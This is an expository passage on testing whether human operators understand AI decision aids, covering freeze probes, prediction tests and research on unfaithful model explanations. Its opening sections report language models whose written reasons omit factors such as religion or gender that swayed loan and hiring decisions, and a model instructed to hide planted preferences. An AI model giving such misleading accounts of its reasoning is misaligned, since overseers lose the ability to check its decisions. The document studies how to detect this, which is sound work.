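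Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for unacknowledged influences that nobody had planted. They had seven language models screen job, loan and university applications. For each factor, they made pairs of applications intended to differ only in that factor, for instance by changing the name "Neil" to "Neila". They counted the pairs in which the decision flipped and tested whether more flips went one way than the other. They reported a factor as unacknowledged only if the models cited it in no more than 30% of the flipped decisions.

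In the hiring task, five of the seven models favoured female candidates, usually without citing gender. Over 2,500 applications in the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Neither explanation cited religion, so a loan officer who read both carefully would have had no reason to suspect that religion played a part.

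Arcuschin and colleagues also tested their method on planted preferences. They instructed one model to favour or disfavour certain applicants, and to hide this in half of the 80 test cases and state it openly in the other half. The method detected 85% of the hidden preferences and correctly left out all the open ones. It has two limitations that matter for an answer key. It can find only factors that were proposed for testing, in this case by another language model, and some edits change more than intended. An automated check for such edits removed 42% of the candidate factors.

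A tendency across thousands of applications can establish the correct answer to "Does religious affiliation influence this aid's loan decisions?" but not to "Did it influence this decision?" Each model gave only one response per version of an application, so a single flipped pair could be chance.

Mayne and colleagues make the case that explanations from language models are nevertheless informative. They had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted the answer to a similar case, once with the explanation and once without. Mayne and colleagues scored the benefit as

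(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it).

If an explanation raises predictors' accuracy from 80% to 85%, it achieves a quarter of the possible improvement. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the 18 models' explanations achieved between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and cited a principle against taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which contradicted that principle.

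These results are compatible with the hint experiments. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. A hint lets the model reach an answer without the reasoning, so hint experiments probably make models look less faithful than they are on hard problems. But a model may not need much written reasoning for a yes-or-no decision about a job applicant either, which is the kind of recommendation that people approve. Explanations can help operators on average and still be too unreliable to use as the standard for grading operators' answers.

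### What a tester can key without knowing the whole basis

A tester who can rerun the aid can find out what happens when an input changes, even if nobody can fully explain the aid's recommendation. Karvonen and colleagues built their method on this. In one of their cases, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a random-number function with parameters named "max" and "min", but "max" did not set the maximum. The model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, and in 1 of 30 when Karvonen and colleagues renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

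Language models can give different outputs for the same input, so *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run is not definitive evidence about faithfulness. Karvonen and colleagues repeat each run for the same reason. They count the claim that an edit changes the behaviour as true if the edit moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it moved it by at most 15. They leave results in between out of the test. This is sensible because, with 30 responses with the edit and 30 without it, the standard error of the difference can be as high as 13 points, so a shift of 20 points could easily be chance.

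Their method also produces a written explanation of each behaviour, but they use only the measured outcomes as the answer key because they expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete. An employer could do the same with an aid that screens CVs. To find the answer to "Would the aid still recommend an interview if this CV did not mention Spanish?", a tester runs the aid 30 times on each version of the CV. The question "What was the main reason for the recommendation?" has no such key and should not carry marks.

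A tester's answer key can sometimes list factors that the recommendation was not based on. The air-defence aid never receives flight plans, so an operator who says it flagged Track A for departing from its flight plan is wrong. Ruling out a factor this way is riskier with a language model, which may infer a missing attribute from another, such as gender from a first name.

### When "cannot tell" is the right answer

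Even with a complete key, the tester may know things that the display does not show. Suppose the display for Track A lists 3 points for silence, 1 for descent and 1 for speed, but not the threshold. The tester asks, "From this display alone, would the aid still flag the aircraft if it levelled off?" The right answer is "cannot tell", because the display does not show whether 4 points are enough. If the test offers only yes and no, an operator who guesses yes gets a mark for a conclusion the display does not support. The question needs the words "from this display alone" because an operator who learned the threshold in training could otherwise answer it correctly.

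*Explained, yet misunderstood* (Kalff and Simbeck, 2025) describes an experiment with 410 human-resources managers in Germany. Kalff and Simbeck recreated a commercial dashboard that ranks job applicants and made three new versions of it. The first added the important features behind the ranking, the second added "what if?" explanations of what would change the result, and the third added the model's general ranking criteria. Every manager assessed the original dashboard and then one of the new versions. For each dashboard, they judged five statements, such as "The data foundation is known", by answering "yes", "no" or "you can't tell", so random guessing would average 1.67 correct answers.

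All three explanations raised the managers' ratings of the dashboard, by an average of 0.2 to 0.3 points, but mostly did not raise their scores. The table groups the managers by self-rated AI literacy and gives their mean number of correct answers before and after the explanation.

| Explanation added | Low literacy | Medium literacy | High literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
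| "What if?" | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

\* Statistically significant change.

The one group that improved greatly had started with the lowest score, which Kalff and Simbeck find surprising, so some of the gain may be a return to a more typical level. Everyone also saw the original dashboard first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the second score. Because Kalff and Simbeck took the right answers from what each dashboard displayed, the experiment tested whether managers could read a dashboard, not whether they knew why an aid had ranked the applicants as it did.

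In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied what people do when an explanation lacks the information they want. They first interviewed nine people about explanations of an AI system that scored applications for a higher credit limit. The participants mostly read the explanations correctly, but rarely recognised when one could not answer a question. One explanation was a curve showing how an applicant's score would change if one feature changed. All nine used the shape of such curves to judge which features had mattered most for the current score, which the curves do not show. Giving them further explanations on a dashboard or through a chatbot did not reliably correct such mistakes. Some people took the new explanation as confirmation of what they already believed.

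Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online. Each saw either these curves or a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the score. One group saw only the explanation. Another could question a chatbot that pointed out when the explanation did not support a conclusion. A third used the full Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that also supplied another explanation that did answer the question. Everyone then took a ten-question test without the chatbot. For six of the questions the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation", and this is how often people chose it:

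| Help before the test | Contribution chart | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that pointed out the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Indiscriminate use of "cannot tell" is unlikely to explain the chatbot groups' gain, because with the contribution chart, accuracy on the four answerable questions also rose, from 67.6% with the explanation alone to 80.4% with the Navigator. The chatbot groups also spent about six minutes longer on the study, which may explain some of their advantage.

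Xuan and colleagues recommend that evaluations include such unanswerable questions. Testers should score them separately from the answerable ones, because someone who always chose "cannot tell" in this test would have got 60% overall without understanding anything. The paper's separate scores are also safer to cite than its overall score, which is inconsistent with them. The paper gives an overall accuracy of 49.3% for people who saw only the contribution chart, but their scores of 67.6% on the four answerable questions and 28.7% on the six unanswerable ones average 44.3%.

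## Stopping a simulation to ask questions

A tester with an answer key still has to decide when to ask. Operators who answer after an exercise know how it ended, and may think up a reason for Track A's flag that never occurred to them when they approved it. If they can see the screen while answering, they can read the reason off the display. Human-factors researchers avoid both problems by stopping a simulation partway, hiding the displays and asking at once. These questions are called freeze probes, and the best-known technique that uses them is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Endsley developed it in the late 1980s, and researchers first used it mostly in fighter simulators.

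### How SAGAT works

The tester first finds out what the operator needs to know, usually through a goal-directed task analysis. The tester interviews people who know the job and lists the operator's goals, the decisions each goal involves, and the information each decision requires. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, give the example of an air traffic controller who has to prevent collisions. The controller must perceive where each aircraft is, comprehend where it is heading, and project whether its path will cross another's. The tester then writes a question for each of these requirements.

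Endsley gives instructions for running the test in a chapter of *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995). Participants first practise on three to five stops. In the test, the simulator freezes at random moments, because participants notice and prepare if the freezes follow particular events or come at the same time in every run. It doesn't freeze in the first three to five minutes, when people are still building a picture of the situation, or twice within a minute. At each freeze, the displays go blank and everyone in the simulation answers questions at the same time, without talking. The simulation resumes after a fixed time, whether or not they have finished.

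At each stop, the tester asks questions drawn at random from the full list. Endsley advises against asking only about the feature under evaluation, because people shift their attention to whatever they expect to be asked about. If a tester asked only about the aid, the operators' answers might improve from one run to the next while they paid less and less attention to the aircraft.

The simulator's computer records the true values at the moment of the freeze. An expert with access to all the information answers the questions the computer cannot, including many about meaning. An answer counts as correct if it is close enough, such as within 10 miles per hour of an aircraft's actual speed, and a question left blank counts as wrong. Endsley encourages guessing and does not penalise it, since people also rely on assumptions and experience when they make real decisions. In a test of whether operators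 understand an aid, however, an operator who is certain of a wrong reading scores the same as one who guesses wrongly and knows they are guessing. A few variants of SAGAT add confidence ratings to true-or-false probes to tell the two apart.

A version for nuclear control rooms, which Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø describe in the same volume, scores answers more informatively. It covers 35 measurements, such as the level in the reactor's pressuriser. Operators say how each has changed recently, how it compares with normal, and how they expect it to change in the next few minutes. The computer draws 12 of the resulting 105 questions at each freeze. Reporting a real change counts as a hit, overlooking one as a miss, rightly reporting no change as a correct rejection, and reporting a change that did not happen as a false alarm. False alarms lower the score, so an operator cannot do well by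 reporting changes everywhere.

The same scoring works for the inputs to the air-defence aid. Suppose the tester asks which of the four inputs added points to Track A. The operator with the wrong reading names speed and descent (two hits), leaves out the airway (a correct rejection) and overlooks the transponder (a miss). The operator scores three out of four but has missed the only input that every flag requires, so the tester has to look at which answers are wrong as well as how many.

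### Asking while the task runs

The main alternative to SAGAT is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which leaves the simulation running and the displays on. As Green and colleagues describe it, operators get an alert that a question is waiting, accept the question when they have a quiet moment, and answer it. Their score is the time they take to answer correctly. The reasoning is that people who work with displays don't need to memorize everything on them. An operator who has the answer in mind will reply fastest, one who knows where to look will need slightly longer, and one who has lost track of the situation will be slowest. Testers also use simpler real-time probes, which they can build into the scenario by having a colleague ask the question as part of the job.

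If the aid's display stays on during the question and lists the points for each input, an operator who misunderstood the basis for the flag can look up which input gave Track A the most points and answer correctly. This tests whether operators can find the basis when they need it. To learn whether an operator already knew the basis when approving the flag, the tester has to hide the display.

### How well the methods work

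Endsley compared these methods in a 2021 meta-analysis of 243 studies. One of her main measures was sensitivity, the percentage of studies in which a method detected an expected difference in awareness, such as one between experts and novices. Sensitivity was 94% for SAGAT, 64% for SPAM and 73% for other real-time probes. SAGAT and SPAM predicted people's performance about equally well.

The difference in sensitivity between SAGAT and SPAM is probably smaller than these figures suggest. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 meta-review by Moens, Lydon and Cucurachi, the 94% comes from 64 studies that used SAGAT as Endsley intended, by freezing the scenario partway, analysing each level or question separately and including enough participants. Across all 152 SAGAT studies the figure was 85.5%, and Moens and colleagues mention no similar selection behind the 64% for SPAM. Endsley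 also invented SAGAT. Sensitivity also depends on the researchers' expectations, since a method that correctly finds no difference where they expected one counts as having failed.

The meta-review covers 14 systematic reviews, which together draw on at least 477 studies and 38 tools for measuring situation awareness. Moens and colleagues found little evidence on the quality of most tools, and recommend SAGAT as current best practice. Evidence on SAGAT's own reliability is also limited. One study of nursing students reported an internal consistency between 0.37 and 0.72, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. One of the reviews found that SAGAT scores did not predict performance in sport, perhaps because physical ability matters so much there.

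*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which pools 87 studies, found only a moderate positive association between how aware people are of a situation and how well they perform. Green and colleagues therefore warn testers not to assume that an operator who performed well had good awareness.

Critics of SAGAT argue that hiding the displays turns it into a memory test. Endsley replies that people could still answer after a freeze of five or six minutes without their memory fading, and her meta-analysis found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory. This shows that people can report what they noticed, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because an expert may never have memorized a number that is always on the screen. The objection is weaker for questions about how the aid works in general. An operator who knows that silence is worth 3 points should still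 know it when the screen is dark, but may well have forgotten whether Track A was on the airway.

Another objection is that freezes disrupt the task. Endsley's 1995 chapter reports an experiment on whether merely expecting a freeze changes performance. Six former fighter pilots each flew 15 simulated missions against four computer-controlled aircraft. In five missions they knew there would be no freeze. In the other ten they knew there might be one, and the simulation stopped for two minutes in five of these. Kills and losses did not differ significantly between the three conditions. With only six pilots, this is weak evidence that freezes do no harm. The analysis also treated the 90 missions as unrelated, so it did not account for differences in skill between the pilots, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

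Moens and colleagues report that in Endsley's meta-analysis, none of the 11 studies that looked for harm from SAGAT found any, while 6 of 15 studies found that SPAM worsened performance or workload. But one construction study found SPAM less intrusive than SAGAT. SPAM scores are also related to workload. Operators can postpone a question until they are less busy, so SPAM may miss the busy moments when they are most likely to approve a recommendation without checking it.

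Reviews disagree about whether SAGAT is intrusive partly because some look for effects on performance and workload, while others look for changes in awareness itself. Questions about an aid could easily change awareness. If the tester asks which input gave Track A the most points and lists the transponder as a possible answer, the operator with the wrong reading learns that the transponder might matter. A tester can limit this by saving the most revealing questions for the last freeze, but then the questions are no longer drawn fully at random.

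The practical drawbacks are harder to answer. Someone has to do the task analysis and write the questions, which rarely suit another job or system. Most real work also cannot be paused to ask them. Green and colleagues argue that this effort is probably justified when a new system is expected to affect operators' awareness.

### Turning the questions towards the AI

The questions in SAGAT and SPAM are about the situation, not the aid. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, apply Endsley's three levels to the AI system's behaviour. Perception means knowing what the system did, including the inputs it used. Comprehension means knowing why it did so and how this relates to its goals. Projection means knowing what it will do next, what it would do with other inputs, or what would have to change for it to give a different result. They propose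 a test like SAGAT with questions on each level.

For the air-defence aid, a tester could freeze the simulation with Tracks A to D on the screen and ask one question at each level.

| Level | Question | Correct answer | Answer from the wrong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: what did the aid do? | "Did the aid flag Track B or Track C?" | Track C | Track B, unless the operator remembers seeing the flag |
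| Comprehension: why did it do so? | "Which input gave Track A the most points?" | The silent transponder (3 of 5 points) | Speed or descent |
| Projection: what would it do next? | "Track D starts to descend. Will the aid flag it?" | No (2 points) | Yes |

The perception question mostly tests whether operators were watching. An operator who misunderstands the aid will still answer correctly if they saw the flag on Track C, and one who understands it perfectly may have to infer the answer if they looked away. But an operator who reports a flag on Track B may have filled a gap in their memory with what they expected the aid to do, which is a clue to their mental model.

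The tester should therefore report each level separately. An operator with the wrong reading who watches the screen closely could get every perception question right, and an average over all three levels would hide the failures on the other two. The projection questions also need a mix of right answers. For example, the tester could ask both "Will the aid flag Track D if it starts to descend?" (no) and "Would the aid flag Track D if its transponder fell silent?" (yes, because it would then have 4 points). Someone who always says no will get only one of them right, and the operator with the wrong reading will get both wrong.

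To mark these answers, the tester needs the aid's log as well as the simulator's usual record. The tester can check answers to the projection questions by rerunning the aid from the frozen state.

Researchers can easily slip back into asking about the situation. Sanneman and Shah give the example of a rover that chooses where to look for water on another planet. At a freeze, they would ask the engineer for the rover's current battery level, the power it needs to reach its next stop, and whether the battery will last for the journey and the scientific work there. These questions are useful for someone responsible for the rover's health, but an engineer could answer all three without knowing why the rover chose that stop over another. A question such as "Which feature of the rocks made this stop worth more than the nearest one?" would come closer to testing whether the engineer understands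 the basis for the choice.

### What probes have found about AI teammates

Researchers used probes to study automation long before the current interest in explanations. Green and colleagues describe an experiment by Endsley in which operators understood a situation less well under full automation than when they did some or all of the work themselves. An operator who only approves recommendations may also understand the situation less well.

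*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* used freeze probes to test whether explanations help when a person and an AI agent build a house together in the video game Minecraft. The agent gathered materials and made parts, and the person put up the building. The agent used one small decision tree to infer what the person was doing and another to choose its own actions.

Forty-eight people watched about ten minutes of play in each of three conditions. In one they saw no explanation, in another they saw a short phrase stating what the agent had inferred and decided, and in the third they saw the agent's decision trees with the active branches highlighted. Every two minutes the session stopped for multiple-choice questions, three for each level. The first level covered the current state of the game and both players, the second covered what the agent could do and which features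 it considered, and the third covered what it would do next or with different inputs.

| Explanation | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrase | no significant change | better | no significant change |
| Decision trees | no significant change | better | better |

(All compared with no explanation.)

It makes sense that only the trees improved prediction. The phrase stated what the agent had decided, but the trees also included the conditions under which it would decide something else. Because the trees were the agent's actual decision rules, they were a completely faithful explanation. The result does not show that an approximate explanation of a more complicated system would help people predict it.

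The experiment also departed from Endsley's instructions. It paused the game every two minutes, so participants could predict the freezes and prepare for them. Participants also watched the game instead of playing it. Endsley warned in a 1995 chapter that nobody knew how much the awareness of people passively watching a task differs from that of people doing it. Spectators have more time to study a decision tree than players who are trying to build a house.

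In a second experiment in the same paper, researchers timed 30 people as they built the house with the agent under the same three conditions. All had at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience. The researchers did not freeze the simulation because they did not want to disturb the task. They divided the participants into 17 experts and 13 novices based on how fast each had built the house alone.

Novices finished significantly sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, and also sooner than with the trees. Experts took longer with an explanation than without one. They were also slower when shown both of the agent's trees than when shown only the one for its own actions. The researchers suggest that the agent already behaved much as the experts expected, so reading the explanation took more time than it saved. Yet participants as a whole rated the agent with the decision trees as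 more intelligent and a better teammate than the agent without an explanation.

The explanation that gave the best probe scores in the first experiment did not give the best performance in the second. This doesn't show that understanding the agent was useless, because the two experiments had different participants and the second did not measure how well anyone understood the agent while building. The groups of experts and novices were also small, and the researchers defined them only after seeing the data. The results support Sanneman and Shah's advice to measure workload as well as awareness, since an operator may understand an explanation and still have no time to read it during the task.

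In *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, an AI system proposed a solution to a high-stakes problem and a person made the final decision. This is closer to a recommendation aid than the Minecraft agent, which was a teammate that acted by itself. The researchers varied how much people saw of the information behind the system's proposals, how they assessed a proposal, and how reliable the system was. Showing people this information improved their situation awareness and performance, and made them less likely to rely on the system too much. Participants could also tell when not to follow its advice.

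This is encouraging, but it does not show that the participants knew the basis of each proposal. Someone with the same information as the system can work out their own solution and reject a proposal that differs from it. Likewise, an air-defence operator who hears that the failing airliner has lost power can refuse to treat it as hostile without knowing how many points the aid gave for silence.

### Fitting probes into operational tests

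Before military systems enter service, they usually go through an operational test, in which ordinary users try them under conditions as close as possible to real operations. Green and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses complain that testers measure situation awareness inconsistently in these tests, mostly with questionnaires and rarely by objective means.

Their advice depends on what the system is for. If it might affect awareness but was not designed to improve it, an established questionnaire may be enough. If it is meant partly to improve awareness, as most command-and-control systems are, the requirements should state which of Endsley's levels it will improve and how. Testers should then use objective measures to compare operators who have the new system with operators who have the old one. By analogy, a developer who claims that an aid's explanations help operators understand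 it should say what operators will be able to comprehend or predict, and test them with and without the explanations.

Freezing a full exercise would spoil its realism, so Green and colleagues suggest adding small tests to it. These could be realistic missions in a simulator or short excursions, which are separate parts of the exercise that last less than a day and may involve only some of the participants. The testers restrict what can happen in an excursion so that they know the true situation throughout, and they ask their questions when it pauses. To test whether users understand an aid, they would also need to log its inputs and outputs during the excursion. Otherwise, they could mark only the answers about the aircraft.

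Green and colleagues also propose a way to avoid interruptions, though they stress that nobody has validated it. Soldiers already report facts that their commanders have requested about the enemy and the surroundings, known as essential elements of information. Testers could mark these routine reports for accuracy, completeness and speed. If commanders also asked why the aid had flagged a track, testers could check the replies against the aid's log. An operator could copy a displayed explanation into the report, so the replies would be most informative for tracks where the tester knows that explanation is incomplete or wrong.

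## Asking people to predict what the AI will recommend

A tester can ask a question such as "Will the aid flag Track D if it starts to descend?" without a simulator. They can show people a list of cases on paper, leave out the aid's recommendations, and ask what the aid will recommend for each. XAI researchers call this forward simulation and widely use it as an objective test of understanding. It is easy to mark because each prediction either matches the aid's output or does not.

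### How a prediction test works

The test usually starts with a learning phase, in which people see cases together with the aid's recommendations and perhaps its explanations. They then predict what the aid will recommend in new cases. The tester gives no feedback on these predictions, because people would keep learning from it. The right answer is whatever the aid recommends, even if the recommendation is bad. For example, the aid flags the airliner that has lost power, so an operator who predicts that it won't is wrong, even though the airliner is harmless.

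The tester also has to decide whether people can see an explanation of the case they are predicting. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that many explanations give the answer away. If the display for a new track lists 3 points for silence, 1 for speed and a threshold of 4, the operator can get the answer by adding. In their forward simulation test, Hase and Bansal therefore showed explanations for the learning cases only. People then need a good memory, and some participants said they found it hard to retain what they had learned. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, had 340 people predict how an AI system would classify wines or mushrooms, with explanations in the form of numerical weights, a decision tree or both. People predicted significantly less accurately when they had to recall the tree than when they could read it. If operators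 will have the explanation in front of them at work, a tester should probably run the test both with and without it visible.

A counterfactual question starts from a case whose outcome the person already knows and asks about a changed version of it. Hase and Bansal showed people a case, the model's output and an edited copy of the case, and asked what the model would do with the copy. Bin Rawshan and colleagues had people make the edit themselves by changing one attribute so that the output changed. For the air-defence aid, the tester could say that the aid flagged Track C (silent, off the airway, level and slow) and ask for one change that would remove the flag. The right answers are that the transponder starts to reply or that the aircraft returns to the airway. An operator who thinks the aid flags fast, descending aircraft would have no sensible change to suggest, because Track C is already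 slow and level.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that people did worse on counterfactual tasks than on forward simulation, which they attribute to having to reason backwards from the result. A tester should therefore report the two scores separately.

As with freeze probes, the right answers need to be balanced. The aid's sixteen input patterns, with four possible single changes to each, give 64 questions, but the recommendation changes in only 20 of them. Someone who always answered "no change" would get 69% of them right without knowing anything about the aid. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by choosing edits that changed the output half the time.

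### What to compare a score with

To interpret a prediction score, the tester needs to know what people could have scored without understanding the aid. Guessing on yes-or-no questions gives 50% on average. On a test of 20 such questions, a guesser has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. On a test of four, the chance of getting all of them right is one in sixteen, so a perfect score on such a short test is weak evidence of understanding. An operator can also beat guessing by always answering "no". The aid flags seven of its sixteen patterns, so that operator would get nine right. If the test has equal numbers of flagged and unflagged tracks, the same operator scores only 50%.

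To find out whether an explanation helped, the tester also needs to know how well people predict without it. In Hase and Bansal's forward simulation test, people studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, predicted its outputs for new cases, studied the same 16 examples again with explanations, and then predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. Hase and Bansal measured the explanation's effect as the gain from the first round of predictions to the second. Because people had also studied the examples twice by then, a control group that restudied them without explanations would have made the comparison firmer.

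Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 students. One model predicted whether film reviews were positive, and another predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted about 63% of the first model's outputs and 71% of the second's. LIME, a method that lists the most influential features with estimated weights, raised accuracy for the income model by 11 percentage points. None of the other nine combinations of model and explanation brought a clear gain across both kinds of test, though some may have helped by amounts too small to detect with so few participants. A tester who measured only the final scores might have credited the explanations with accuracy that participants already had.

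Some researchers have language models make the predictions to save the cost of recruiting people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that the models can make these predictions without using the explanations. They may be useful for trying out questions, but their scores can't show what an operator understands.

### When people assume that the AI agrees with them

People can also score well by working out the right decision themselves and assuming that the AI will reach it too. Yang, Vong and colleagues call this belief projection in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (2021). They showed people photographs and asked which of two labels, such as "barn" or "flagpole", an AI system had chosen for each. The AI had mislabelled two-thirds of the photographs.

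| Predictor | AI was right | AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Knows the right label and assumes the AI does too | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Predicts the AI perfectly | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 76 participants without explanations | 85% | 33% | 50% |
| 66 participants with explanations | 79% | 44% | 55% |

The first three rows are idealised predictors that Yang and colleagues used for comparison. Participants who saw no explanations most resembled the predictor that assumes agreement with the AI. They were also worse at predicting the AI's mistakes when the categories were familiar, which is a concern for studies that test experts. Explanations made people better at predicting the AI's mistakes and slightly worse at predicting its correct answers.

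The overall score depends heavily on how often the AI is right in the test. If the AI had labelled 90% of the photographs correctly, and the group without explanations had still predicted its answer 85% of the time when it was right and 33% of the time when it was wrong, that group would have scored about 80% overall. A tester who drew cases at random from a reliable AI's record could easily mistake that score for good understanding.

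Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs for each answer the model could give, so a person who knew every correct answer and always predicted it would score 50%. In a preliminary study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues tried to make prior knowledge less useful by telling people that the AI sorted mushrooms into "Type 1" and "Type 2" without saying which type was poisonous.

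Hiding the meaning is not practical with trained air-defence operators, who will recognise a suspicious aircraft whatever the labels say. Their test needs tracks on which a competent operator would disagree with the aid. One is the failing airliner, which the aid flags and a competent operator would not. Another is an aircraft that intelligence reports have identified as hostile but whose transponder replies, which the aid never flags. The tester can also ask operators for their own judgement of each track and separately score the tracks where that judgement differs from the aid's recommendation, because doing well on those shows that an operator has learned something about the aid.

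### Choosing cases that expose a wrong reading

The operator with the wrong reading would get full marks even on balanced cases if they all came from the nine patterns on which the true rule and the "fast and descending" reading agree. In two of these patterns, a silent aircraft is descending fast, either on or off the airway, and both rules flag it. Neither rule flags the aircraft in the other seven.

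The aid's rule and the operator's wrong reading of it disagree on seven patterns, so these can show which one an operator is using. Five are silent aircraft that the aid flags although they are not both fast and descending. In the other two, the aircraft is fast and descending but its transponder replies, so the aid does not flag it. An operator who always says "yes" would get five of the seven right, so a tester might use only two of the flagged patterns along with the two unflagged ones. An operator with the wrong reading would get all four wrong. A guesser would do so only about one time in sixteen, so a score of zero suggests a definite wrong idea more than ignorance.

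A random sample of everyday cases may include none that separate the two readings. If one track in 50 separates them, a random test of 20 tracks will include none of those tracks about two times in three, so the tester has to look for them deliberately.

One operator might also think that the aid flags anything silent, and another that it flags any aircraft with at least two of the four warning signs. This six-question test distinguishes both of these misreadings, and the original one, from the true rule.

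| Track | Does the aid flag it? | "Fast and descending" | "Anything silent" | "Any two signs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, on airway, descending, fast | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Silent, off airway, level, slow | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Silent, on airway, level, fast | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Silent, on airway, level, slow | no | no | yes | no |
| Replies, off airway, descending, fast | no | yes | no | yes |
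| Replies, off airway, level, fast | no | no | no | yes |
| Right answers | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

An operator who wrongly thinks the aid flags every silent track will predict five of the six recommendations correctly and miss only the fourth. An operator who understands the rule but misreads one track will also get five. The tester should therefore include several versions of the fourth track, with different speeds and heights, so that a slip is not mistaken for a misconception.

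A tester can write down the few misreadings of a real aid that seem most likely, such as those that a displayed explanation suggests or that fit most of the training cases, though nobody can list every pattern or every possible misreading. The tester can then apply each misreading as a rule to logged cases and pick those where its prediction differs from the aid's output. If operators never saw such a case in training, their failure on the test may be due more to the training than to them, since nothing they saw contradicted the misreading.

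### Predicting well while naming the wrong rule

How well people predict an AI's recommendations can differ from how well they explain them, even when they have learned something real about the AI. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree. In each question, participants saw a wandering curve and predicted whether an AI would put it in Class A or Class B. The researchers had added a peak to every Class A curve and a valley to every Class B curve, in a random place. The curves also had natural peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the added one was hard to spot by eye.

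The explanation was a coloured heatmap that showed which part of the curve the AI had supposedly used, but not whether to look for a peak or a valley there. There was no real AI, so Baer and colleagues could set the answer key and control exactly how correct the explanations were. In one group, the highlighted region matched the decisive part of the curve completely. In the others, they shifted it sideways so that the overlap was 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without, with the heatmap visible throughout. Guessing would give an average accuracy of .50. Afterwards, participants described in their own words the pattern they thought the AI used.

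| Correctness of the explanations | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. Baer and colleagues detected no drop between 70% and 55%, and could rule out one as large as .10, or two extra mistakes in 20 questions. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of .148 to a gain of .017. Baer and colleagues suggest that understanding drops sharply somewhere between 100% and 70%, but they could not determine where.

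Scores also varied in ways the averages don't show. With fully correct explanations, participants fell into two clusters, one with high scores and one near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody scored above .75. Less correct explanations reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, while the rest were close to guessing even with fully correct explanations. The mean of .690 for the fully correct group therefore poorly describes a typical participant in it, and testers should report the full distribution of scores.

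In the group with fully correct explanations, 23 people scored .8 or more. Someone guessing would score that high about once in 170 attempts, so luck explains almost none of these scores. Yet only 12 of the 23 named the rule correctly, while nine named a wrong rule and two named none.

The other 11 may still have understood the rule. Baer and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory and note that an abstract pattern in a curve is hard to put into words. Short answers are also hard to mark. The two coders initially agreed on 86.5% of them, and a passing mention of "peaks" could count as correct. Alternatively, people may have learned to connect the shape under the highlighted region with a class without forming an accurate idea of the AI's rule. The opposite mismatch also occurred in the 85% group, where 9 of the 17 people who named the rule correctly scored below .8.

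Baer and colleagues suggest interviewing the accurate predictors or having them think aloud to find out what they had learned. Another way would be to test people on curves for which different rules give different predictions. The researchers generated the test curves in the same way as the training curves, so any habit that worked in training would also work in the test. If someone said that the AI went by the overall trend, a tester could add curves that rise overall but have a valley in the decisive place. If that person still predicted Class B, they were probably using a better rule than the one they described.

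Self-ratings were a poor guide to who could predict the AI's recommendations. In the 100% group, where the explanations were fully correct, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI works. In the 70% and 55% groups, where hardly anyone could predict the recommendations, 40% and 37% still agreed. The five ratings of the explanations, including this one, correlated with prediction accuracy at between .28 and .43 in the 100% group, but most of the correlations were near zero in the other groups. Even in the 100% group, the ratings were almost unrelated to accuracy among people who scored below .8. Baer and colleagues advise caution about that comparison, which splits a small group by the same score it is meant to explain.

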